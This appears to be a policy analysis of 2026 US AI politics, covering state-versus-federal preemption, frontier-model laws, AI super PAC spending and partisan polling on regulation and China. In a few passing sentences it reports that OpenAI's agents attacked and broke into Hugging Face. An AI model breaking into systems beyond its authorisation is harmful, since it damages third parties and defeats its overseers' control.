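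Preemption has become harder to pass since the midterms. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats flipped six governorships and took full control of six more state governments, so more states are likely to regulate AI. This gives the industry a stronger reason to want a national rule, but Democrats, who are less willing to grant one, are taking control of the House. By December 4, members of Congress still had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

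### Why some Republicans sided with the states

Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed national protections for children online and for personal data. Tennessee also had its own law to defend, a 2024 act that gave people rights against AI imitations of their voices, which matters a great deal to Nashville's musicians. Blackburn could therefore support preemption if Congress first wrote a standard she liked.

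Hawley argued on federalist grounds that states should be able to try different approaches to AI. He also distrusts large technology companies and sees preemption without federal rules as a favor to them. His testing bill with Blumenthal fits this view because it would add federal duties for developers.

In June 2025 Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. Governors had already signed laws against AI-made sexual images and other abuses, and did not want Congress to override those laws. Florida's Ron DeSantis called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech and argued that it would stop states from protecting children and limiting data centers' use of power and water.

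These Republicans are hawkish on China. Hawley proposed a bill in January 2025 to cut nearly all AI ties between the two countries, and Blackburn is a longtime critic of Beijing. They evidently don't think beating China requires weaker state laws. Most of the laws they were defending had little to do with frontier models. A rule against fake nude images of teenagers, for example, doesn't hinder the Pentagon. Supporters of preemption made their task harder by trying to override those laws along with the few that apply to OpenAI and Anthropic.

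### What the state frontier laws require

California's frontier law took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish a report on it that summarizes their risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

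New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's approach. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new state office to oversee developers, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also passed a frontier law. Even Fiefia's failed bill in conservative Utah used California's compute threshold, revenue test and 15-day deadline. States are mostly copying one another's rules for frontier models, so the concern about 50 conflicting sets of rules doesn't apply well to this part of AI law.

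California and New York let a developer release a model on the day it publishes the required report, without waiting for approval. Compliance also costs little. If it took 20 full-time employees at $400,000 each, it would cost $8 million a year, which is 1.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties and a tiny fraction of revenue for Google.

In the best-known delays of 2026, Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos, and the federal government held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Since state law caused neither delay, this is reasonable evidence that California's law has not slowed frontier AI development much, although the law is less than a year old and the public cannot see when a company's lawyers advise caution.

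A future state law could do more damage than the current ones. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations. A law like these in either state could act as a national rule, because no leading developer would give up its customers there. The security case for preemption is therefore stronger as a precaution against laws that large states might pass than as an objection to those already in force.

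### How preemption divided the FRONTIER Act's sponsors

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years in exchange for federal duties on developers. It would also have kept a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats in force through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That law helps companies warn the government and one another about attacks, and it has long had support in both parties. Under the draft, a member of Congress who wanted to keep the law would also have had to accept the freeze on state regulation.

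The bill they introduced in July was narrower. It would still let states enforce general laws, protect minors and set rules for businesses that use AI, but it would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Those subjects are the core of the frontier laws in California and New York, so those two states would still lose the most authority.

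Two weeks after the election, Trahan released a summary of a new version with what she calls "floor preemption." It would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and preempt weaker ones. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but another state could not keep a 30-day deadline. The comparison is harder when a state law is stricter in some ways and weaker in others. If a state required faster reports than Congress but no audits, a court would have to decide whether to judge each duty separately or the law as a whole.

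If federal law sets only a floor, the industry loses most of what it wanted, because every state could still add stricter rules. Many Republicans accepted audits and emergency orders because they wanted relief from state laws. Democrats have less reason to offer that relief in exchange for audits and emergency orders now that they will control the House. Obernolte may dislike both the floor and the new version's extra reporting duties.

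The dispute has divided the bill's two sponsors just before its best chance of a House vote. But it is not the only obstacle, since the July version got no committee vote even when both sponsors supported it.

A compromise on frontier models is possible. Fiefia, one of the most prominent Republican opponents of preemption, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts. Schruers says "preemption for its own sake" is not his goal. They would still have to agree on whether California could impose stricter rules if Congress set a standard and then failed to update it.

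### What the election money bought

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

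Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.5 million by March 31, 2026, according to federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Nearly all of it came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Leading the Future's first-quarter *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists a single contribution, $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm.

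Public First's money is harder to trace. Its two party arms had raised $29.2 million by September 30, according to Transformer's page on the Republican arm, *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). About 80 percent of that came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company has stipulated that its money can't go to elections. This condition has limited effect because the gift frees other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC.

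The other network, Leading the Future, also faces a complaint about secrecy. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed it with the Federal Election Commission in May, alleging that the network's party arms had used shell companies to hide whom they paid (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a tracker showing that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports a higher combined total, with at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. The Public First figure comes from the group itself, and filings show only $26.4 million in direct campaign spending by its two party arms. The rest presumably went to other activities,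 such as issue ads.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First's network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | $15.03 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $599,445 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
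| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |

Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future campaigned against him as a warning to others. Public First, on the other side, spent nearly twice as much and still lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress without gaining an ally. It also lost a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after OpenAI employees objected.

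In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. The money may have hurt her, but Democrats won in many unlikely places that night, and Republicans backed by Public First lost too, so the results can't show how many votes the spending moved in either direction.

Win rates are even less informative, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the group's 48 candidates won and two of its races were still uncalled, while 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

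Campaign help does not guarantee later support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules. Public First can rely more safely on some of its winners, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both will now have a vote in the House on whether to override state laws like theirs.

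Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million. Its spokesman points out that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, so united Republicans could block a testing law. But if Congress passes nothing, the laws in California and New York remain in force, so the network can get the national rule it wants only by helping to pass a bill.

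## What Republican and Democratic voters want

Most voters in both parties want more AI regulation than the country has now. Republicans worry less than Democrats about how fast AI is developing and care more about the US leading the world in it. When pollsters ask people to choose between safety and staying ahead of China, the answers depend heavily on the wording. Few voters in either party consider AI their most important issue.

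### The pace of AI and the importance of leading

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 64 percent of all adults (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

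AP-NORC also asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. Slightly fewer than half of adults rated competition with China that highly, the lowest share among the six goals the newspaper lists. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to do so.

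Trump's main argument for speed is that it would help the US beat China, a goal that ranks fairly low with the public. But survey respondents could rate every goal highly, so their answers don't show what they would give up to achieve this one.

Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, said it was extremely or very important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Another third of each party said it was somewhat important, while 29 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans said it mattered little or not at all. The parties therefore differ more about how important it is to lead than about whether it is important at all.

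Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead, by 43 to 30 percent. They were also less likely to think it very important for the United States to lead, so believing that China is ahead evidently doesn't by itself make people give US leadership high priority.

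### Support for regulation

In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. The gap between the parties was slightly wider when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, with 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans saying there was too little regulation.

On some questions, Republican and Democratic voters barely differ. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that in March, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favored regulating AI. One possible reason is that Republicans can support rules in general and still think the president's voluntary checks are enough, whereas calling current regulation too weak also criticizes Trump, who is responsible for much of it. But *Views of AI and data centers*,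 by the Democratic-aligned project Navigator Research, doesn't fit this explanation well. It found in December 2025 that 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. They had expected a larger difference because Republicans are usually more skeptical of regulating business. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that party had no significant effect among people of similar age, race, education, gender, income and ideology. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so taking ideology into account also removes much of the difference between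 the parties.

Republican distrust of technology companies probably helps explain the support. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found that in November 2025, 58 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that by June 2026 voters considered Big Tech a greater threat than big government, by 52 to 47 percent, whereas in 2019 they had considered big government the greater threat.

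Pollsters have also asked about powers that Congress is considering. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. Cervantes reports in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* that 76 percent of the Democrats and 64 percent of the Republicans surveyed supported a formal review of AI models before release. A week later, the polling firm Verasight found that 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans thought the government should be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk.

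On that question, voters in both parties want more than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would give officials no power to fail a model. But Verasight's wording makes it easy to say yes. The question assumes someone has already found the risk and doesn't mention that officials might be wrong, slow or politically biased. Democrats might answer very differently if asked about letting the Trump administration delay a model for two months.

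| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Leading the world in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Regulation should be stricter | 80% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | There is too little regulation | 77% | 53% |
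| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A formal review should come before release | 76% | 64% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | The government should be able to block a risky system | 83% | 80% |
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | AI should have regulation | 56% | 61% |

### When safety might cost the lead over China

The White House says that strict rules would help China, so several pollsters have asked voters what they would choose if that were true. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, whether they preferred careful or rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters on March 9–10 whether weak or strict regulation was the bigger risk.

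Change Research, which polls mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, and most chose stricter rules (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). That spring, Politico's *Poll* separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't. Politico asked again in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) summarizes the result. The AI Policy Institute had asked 1,040 Americans a similar question in June 2024, according to Time's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

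| Poll | Safety side | Competition side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 for care |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk | 43 to 33, with 23% not sure |
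| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Avoid stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules, including more Republicans than opposed them |
| Politico, spring 2026 | Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | Beat China as quickly as possible, even with fewer safeguards | MAGA voters 42 to 42; 54% of other Trump voters for safety |
| Politico, September 2026 | Accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Don't accept it | Public split |
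| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Prevent the release of tools that terrorists and adversaries could use | Move as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of each party for care |

Fox News got the largest majority for safety partly because its safety option didn't mention a drawback. Most people like the word "careful," and voters could choose that option without accepting that China might pull ahead. Politico's spring question gave a drawback for each option, and MAGA voters split evenly. The AI Policy Institute's safety option mentioned terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made caution sound like a national security policy, so Republicans who wanted to be tough on China could comfortably choose it.

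How pollsters treat undecided people also affects the results. Almost nobody is undecided in the Fox News figures, while nearly a quarter of Napolitan's voters said they were not sure. Among the rest, 57 percent thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. That is still far below 80 percent, so undecided voters explain only part of the difference.

Events probably don't explain the difference between the two polls. Fox News did its survey before Anthropic limited access to Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so if the news alone had moved opinion, Politico's September poll should have found more support for caution. Instead, it found that the public was split, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Some people who saw that possibility but opposed slowing down may have thought China would build the dangerous system anyway. Others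 may have thought disaster was possible but not likely enough to change policy.

Mentioning China probably reduces support for caution most among Republicans. In a May 2026 poll that did not mention China, 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation (Fox News, 2026). Politico's spring poll did mention China, and even among Trump voters outside the MAGA movement, only 54 percent chose safety. The two polls differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the drop came from mentioning China. A better test would split one sample at random and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one.

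In the Napolitan poll, 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats considered limited regulation the bigger risk, the reverse of the usual pattern. But if each party made up about 370 of the 1,000 voters, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 7 points, so it is safest to treat the two parties' answers as similar.

These questions also present a harsher choice than the bills do. Gottheimer and Lawler's 30-day review would probably shorten the US lead by about a month, and no pollster in the table asked about a delay of that length. More than a third of Americans think China is already ahead, so pollsters who ask about losing the lead are asking them to risk something they don't believe the country has.

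Voters generally want both AI safety and an American lead in AI. Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority, across party lines, wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development, and that a majority also favored stricter rules at home. Controls on chip exports let politicians offer both, because they restrict China without slowing American companies. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63 percent of voters wanted to outlaw exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries, including 73 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats. That question was about models rather than chips, but the answers suggest that export limits are popular in both parties, and at least as popular among Republicans as among Democrats.

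Republican and Democratic voters disagree more clearly about working with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. This split is a problem for Sanders's plan, which depends on an agreement with Beijing.

### Younger and older voters on China

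Americans' views on the AI race differ more by age than by party. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over said leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of people under 30. Of those under 30, 36 percent called it not too or not at all important.

Party can't explain the whole gap between the age groups, even though older Americans are more likely to be Republicans. If party alone determined people's answers, two age groups could differ by at most the 20 points that separate Republicans from Democrats, but these groups differ by 30 points.

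Younger and older people seem to support regulation at similar rates. In the Vanderbilt poll, 56 percent of people aged 18 to 29 and 58 percent of those 65 and over supported it. Fox News found in May that voters under 30 were evenly divided on coordinating AI rules with other countries, while voters 65 and over favored it by 54 to 45 percent. Many older voters apparently want the United States both to lead and to work with other countries.

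Young people's lack of interest in the race may have more to do with disliking AI. In an NBC News poll conducted from February 27 to March 3, 2026, the share of voters aged 18 to 34 who viewed AI negatively was 44 points higher than the share who viewed it positively, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried than those 60 or older about how fast AI was developing. Someone who thinks AI will take their first job has little reason to want it developed faster, whoever builds it.

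A politician whose argument rests mainly on China is therefore appealing to older voters, who also turn out at higher rates. Whether that remains a good strategy depends on whether today's young adults change their minds as they age, which a single survey can't measure.

### Polls on government ownership

Pollsters have asked little about nationalization. They have asked somewhat more often about government stakes in companies, and the results seem to conflict. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public, which is the main idea in Sanders's bill. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, and Verasight did the survey that day and the next, so most respondents probably knew very little about the bill.

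Verasight's poll is more useful than most because Verasight randomly varied the question's wording. Support fell 5 points, to 64 percent, when the question named Sanders as the backer, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). If the groups that saw each version were about equal in size, that drop is only slightly more than chance could produce. The result suggests that the idea stays popular even when people know a democratic socialist proposed it.

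Public ownership of companies gets less support when polls describe it less generously. In August 2025, just after the Intel deal, only 23 percent of voters said it was appropriate for the government to take significant ownership of a private company, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). Napolitan asked about the government taking a stake, whereas Verasight offered people a share of the companies. Opinion Today (2026) noted that a CNBC poll in July 2026 also found voters wary of government stakes. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) points out that people tend to like redistribution more in the abstract than in detail.

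The president's party also seems to matter. The Washington Times (2025) reported on another poll taken after the Intel deal, an online survey of 600 people, in which 83 percent of Republicans favored government stakes. Fifty-one percent of Democrats opposed them, although Sanders supported the idea. Republicans may have been approving of Trump more than of public ownership, and the results might have been reversed if a Democratic president had bought the same shares. In the same poll, 71 percent agreed that the United States should retaliate in kind against China for forcing foreign companies into partnerships with firms tied to Beijing. That was the closest question in any of these polls to whether competition with China would justify more state control.

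Voters who support strong regulation may not support government ownership. In a 2023 poll by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 73 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats wanted to regulate big technology companies as public utilities. Private shareholders own many American electric utilities, while state officials control their prices and oversee their service. A voter could want OpenAI to work that way and still oppose a government takeover. None of these polls asked whether the government should run OpenAI or Anthropic.

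### Which party voters trust

Neither party has persuaded voters that it would handle AI better. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more, a gap within the poll's 2.9-point margin of error. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither. In an NBC News poll in early March, 20 percent chose Republicans and 19 percent chose Democrats, while 33 percent said neither was doing a good job and 24 percent said the two were about the same. A Fox News poll in April also found voters closely divided.

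The parties stayed level on voters' trust to handle AI between March and September, even though 67 percent of respondents in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of it and only 31 percent approved. Democrats did not gain an advantage from his unpopularity, perhaps because their plans ranged from private audits to a permanent ban on superintelligence, or because voters had not heard of any of those plans.

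Democrats want more regulation but doubt that the government can do it well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Trump's return to office is the most likely reason. CBS News found in June that most Democrats and independents did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. These doubts make it harder for Democrats in Congress to win support for a bill that gives new powers to Trump's appointees, even among people who want more rules.

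Voters are also unsure who should be in charge. In the December Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry came first even though 8 in 10 voters in the same poll wanted caution. Many people may want companies to be careful without having thought about who would enforce it.

In Politico's spring poll, which offered only the federal government and the states as possible regulators, 59 percent of Trump voters and 51 percent of Harris voters preferred federal regulation. About a quarter of each group preferred the states. These results give some support to advocates of a national rule, but a voter can prefer federal regulation without agreeing to cancel state laws.

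### How much weight the polls can bear

Survey respondents can differ from the public in ways that affect the results. AP-NORC and Pew recruit their panels from randomly chosen addresses, so almost every household has some chance of an invitation. AP-NORC then weights its samples to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and 2024 vote (*July 2026 Methodology*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute and Demand Progress used web panels, which usually consist of people who signed up to take surveys. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates, but not for panel members who are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education.

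The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation also uses panels that people join voluntarily. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a response rate of 7.9 percent in the summer of 2025. In the state and district surveys for the 2026 follow-up, *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, some respondents counted up to ten times as much as others, so a few unusual people could noticeably change the result in a sample of 400.

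Advocacy groups choose the questions in their polls and the order in which they ask them. Demand Progress asked whether people trusted AI companies to put enough priority on safety before it asked about regulation. People who have just said no are more likely to support regulation. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages, but advocacy doesn't explain the overall result. Fox News, Pew and AP-NORC have no campaign to promote, and their polls also show that majorities in both parties are cautious about AI.

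A more serious weakness is that many people have not thought much about AI policy. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 how AI would affect relations between the United States and China over the next ten years, 30 percent said they were not sure. Opinion can also change quickly. The Napolitan News Service found in July 2025 that 48 percent of voters thought AI programs such as ChatGPT were good for America and 28 percent thought they were bad. Eight months later, 39 percent held each view.

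In 2025, the University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against regulating AI before asking what they thought. Respondents found the argument that regulation could harm innovation fairly persuasive, but majorities of both parties still favored all five proposals for domestic regulation (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Support for rules therefore held up when people heard opposing arguments in a calm online briefing, but it may not hold up in a campaign where super PACs spend millions of dollars on one side.

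Even firm opinions don't necessarily affect how people vote. Only 2 percent of voters named AI as the country's most important issue in a July 2026 poll for Puck (2026), and another 2 percent named it second. In CNN's exit poll in November, reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), voters chose the economy, democracy, immigration, health care, foreign policy or crime as their top concern. The shares for those six answers add up to 100 percent, so AI was presumably not an option.

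In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about 6 in 10 said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, and about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Times Leader's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies*. The share calling AI crucial is much higher than Puck's figure because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. About 9 in 10 called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

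Data centers may have influenced more votes than frontier models did. More than half of voters called them a major factor, and large majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. If a planned local data center doesn't change a Republican's vote, a lawmaker's refusal to support a testing bill probably won't either.

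The agreement between the parties might also fade as AI becomes a more familiar political subject. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios (2026) reported that the gap had reached 12 points by May 2026 and had also grown for Nvidia and Meta. A Republican who has come to trust OpenAI may see less need for the government to check its models, although people can trust a company and still want it regulated.

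## Whether a common rival brings the parties together

Republican and Democratic voters may come to disagree more about AI as the parties fight over it. Political scientists have found only limited support for the idea that a common enemy prevents this kind of division. Most politicians in both parties see China as the main rival, and this agreement has helped produce large majorities for chip controls. But it has not made the parties dislike each other less or given them a common policy on American AI companies.

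### Why a threat might unite the parties or divide them

The columnist David Brooks argued in 2019 that Americans would come together once they realized they faced a dangerous foreign enemy. Rachel Myrick, in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), describes two ways this could happen. A hostile act such as an invasion can convince both parties that a danger is real, and the opposition may hold back criticism because the president has better intelligence. This shared information should bring the parties' views of the rival closer together. A threat can also make people think of themselves as Americans first and Democrats or Republicans second, which should make the parties dislike each other less.

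But when parties agree about an enemy, they can also use the threat against each other. In the 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Republican administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, although the United States was well ahead. The accusation was useful to him only because voters in both parties already feared the Soviet Union.

The Cold War is weaker evidence than it looks that a common rival unites the parties. The parties grew further apart on foreign policy after the Soviet Union collapsed, but in the same years Southern conservatives were moving to the Republicans and party leaders were tightening their control of Congress, which could also explain the division. Myrick adds that scholars used the Soviet case both to develop the theory and to test it. The attacks of September 11, 2001, united the parties, but within two years both of Myrick's measures of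 division had reached their highest levels up to that point.

### Speeches and approval ratings during crises

Myrick first studied how members of Congress talked about hostile countries. She collected speeches from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had triggered 71 security crises for the United States, and used software to guess each speaker's party from the words. The more often the software is right, the more the parties' language differs, and if it is right only half the time, they are talking about a country in much the same way. In 2015 and 2016, for example, the word "billion" suggested that a speech about Iran came from a Republican, because Republicans were attacking Barack Obama for sending Tehran $1.7 billion.

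She used speeches because votes can make Congress look more united than it is. Leaders can keep a divisive bill off the floor, so the disagreement never appears in the voting record. Votes on AI call for the same caution, since members have voted on chips but not on mandatory testing.

Crises made little difference to how partisan congressional speeches were. Myrick compared speeches about the same country in different Congresses and found that software was 1.2 percentage points less accurate at identifying a speaker's party during a crisis. The drop was 0.8 points or less once she allowed for how partisan each Congress was overall. Crises in the first half of the twentieth century produced most of the effect. In recent decades, members' speeches about a country have been slightly more partisan during a crisis, though the evidence for that change is weak.

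Myrick measured the gap between how Democrats and Republicans rated the president in 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012. The gap narrowed during a foreign crisis by the equivalent of roughly 3 or 4 percentage points of approval, but half of that effect had gone by the next poll, usually a week or two later. An election year had a larger effect than a crisis, widening the gap by about 6 points.

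### The China experiment and its repeat

In June 2019 Myrick ran an experiment on 2,500 American adults to study the rivalry with China, which has lasted for years, whereas a crisis may last only a few weeks. A fifth of them read nothing. The rest read a short report on China's military expansion, spying and ability to attack American power grids. Half of these readers were told it came from nonpartisan experts, and the other half that it came from the Trump administration. Both descriptions were accurate, because the warnings came from the director of national intelligence, a presidential appointee in charge of career analysts.

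Among people who read no report, Republicans saw China as a greater threat than Democrats did. This gap was about a third as large when the report came from experts, and twice as large when it came from Trump's administration. The administration's report made Republicans more worried, while Democrats who read it were about as worried as Democrats who had read nothing.

In Myrick's study, the experts' report narrowed the party gap on the danger but not on whether using military force against China would be acceptable. Trump's version widened the gap on military force by about 9 percentage points, roughly doubling it.

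Neither version did much to improve relations between the parties. Myrick asked people to rate both parties from 0 to 100. Those who had read nothing rated their own party about 53 points above the other. Reading a report reduced that difference by only 1 to 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Also warning some readers about a coming "ideological battle" with China did not help.

Trump was the only politician in the experiment, so Democrats may have distrusted him in particular rather than Republicans in general. Other researchers addressed this in September 2023 by repeating the experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and adding a version attributed to Joe Biden's administration. This time, support for tougher policies, such as more military spending and less trade with China, rose by similar amounts in both parties, whoever gave the warning. But the warning still did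 not reduce the dislike between the parties.

Both parties had become more worried about China since 2019, so people had less reason to doubt a warning based on who gave it. Myrick's finding that a partisan messenger divides people therefore seems to depend on how much the parties already agree on the subject. Partisan messengers may now divide people over AI as they did over China in 2019, since Trump and some of his allies treat warnings about AI as partisan.

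Agreement among leaders may have to come before unity among the public. In a series of survey experiments, Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, found that a vivid foreign threat did not reduce polarization by itself, but did when people also learned that policymakers agreed about the threat. But people also became more willing to violate norms on the use of force against China. PoliSciData's *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility* summarizes similar research in which a threat strengthened national identity mainly by making people more hostile to outsiders.

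### Competing to look tougher

The Aspen Institute's *Countering Partisanship* (2022) argues that politicians gain by calling their opponents "soft on China," which pushes both parties to exaggerate the threat. It also points out that "tough" is vague when the rivalry covers military power, trade, human rights and technology. A politician can claim to be tough by supporting a larger navy, a tariff or a ban on chip sales.

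The Carnegie Endowment (2023) interviewed congressional staff and described moderates who are concerned about Beijing but don't want China to dominate foreign policy. These moderates hesitate to criticize the consensus on China because voters in both parties like toughness and because China is one of the few subjects on which the parties still cooperate. Public agreement may therefore be wider than private agreement.

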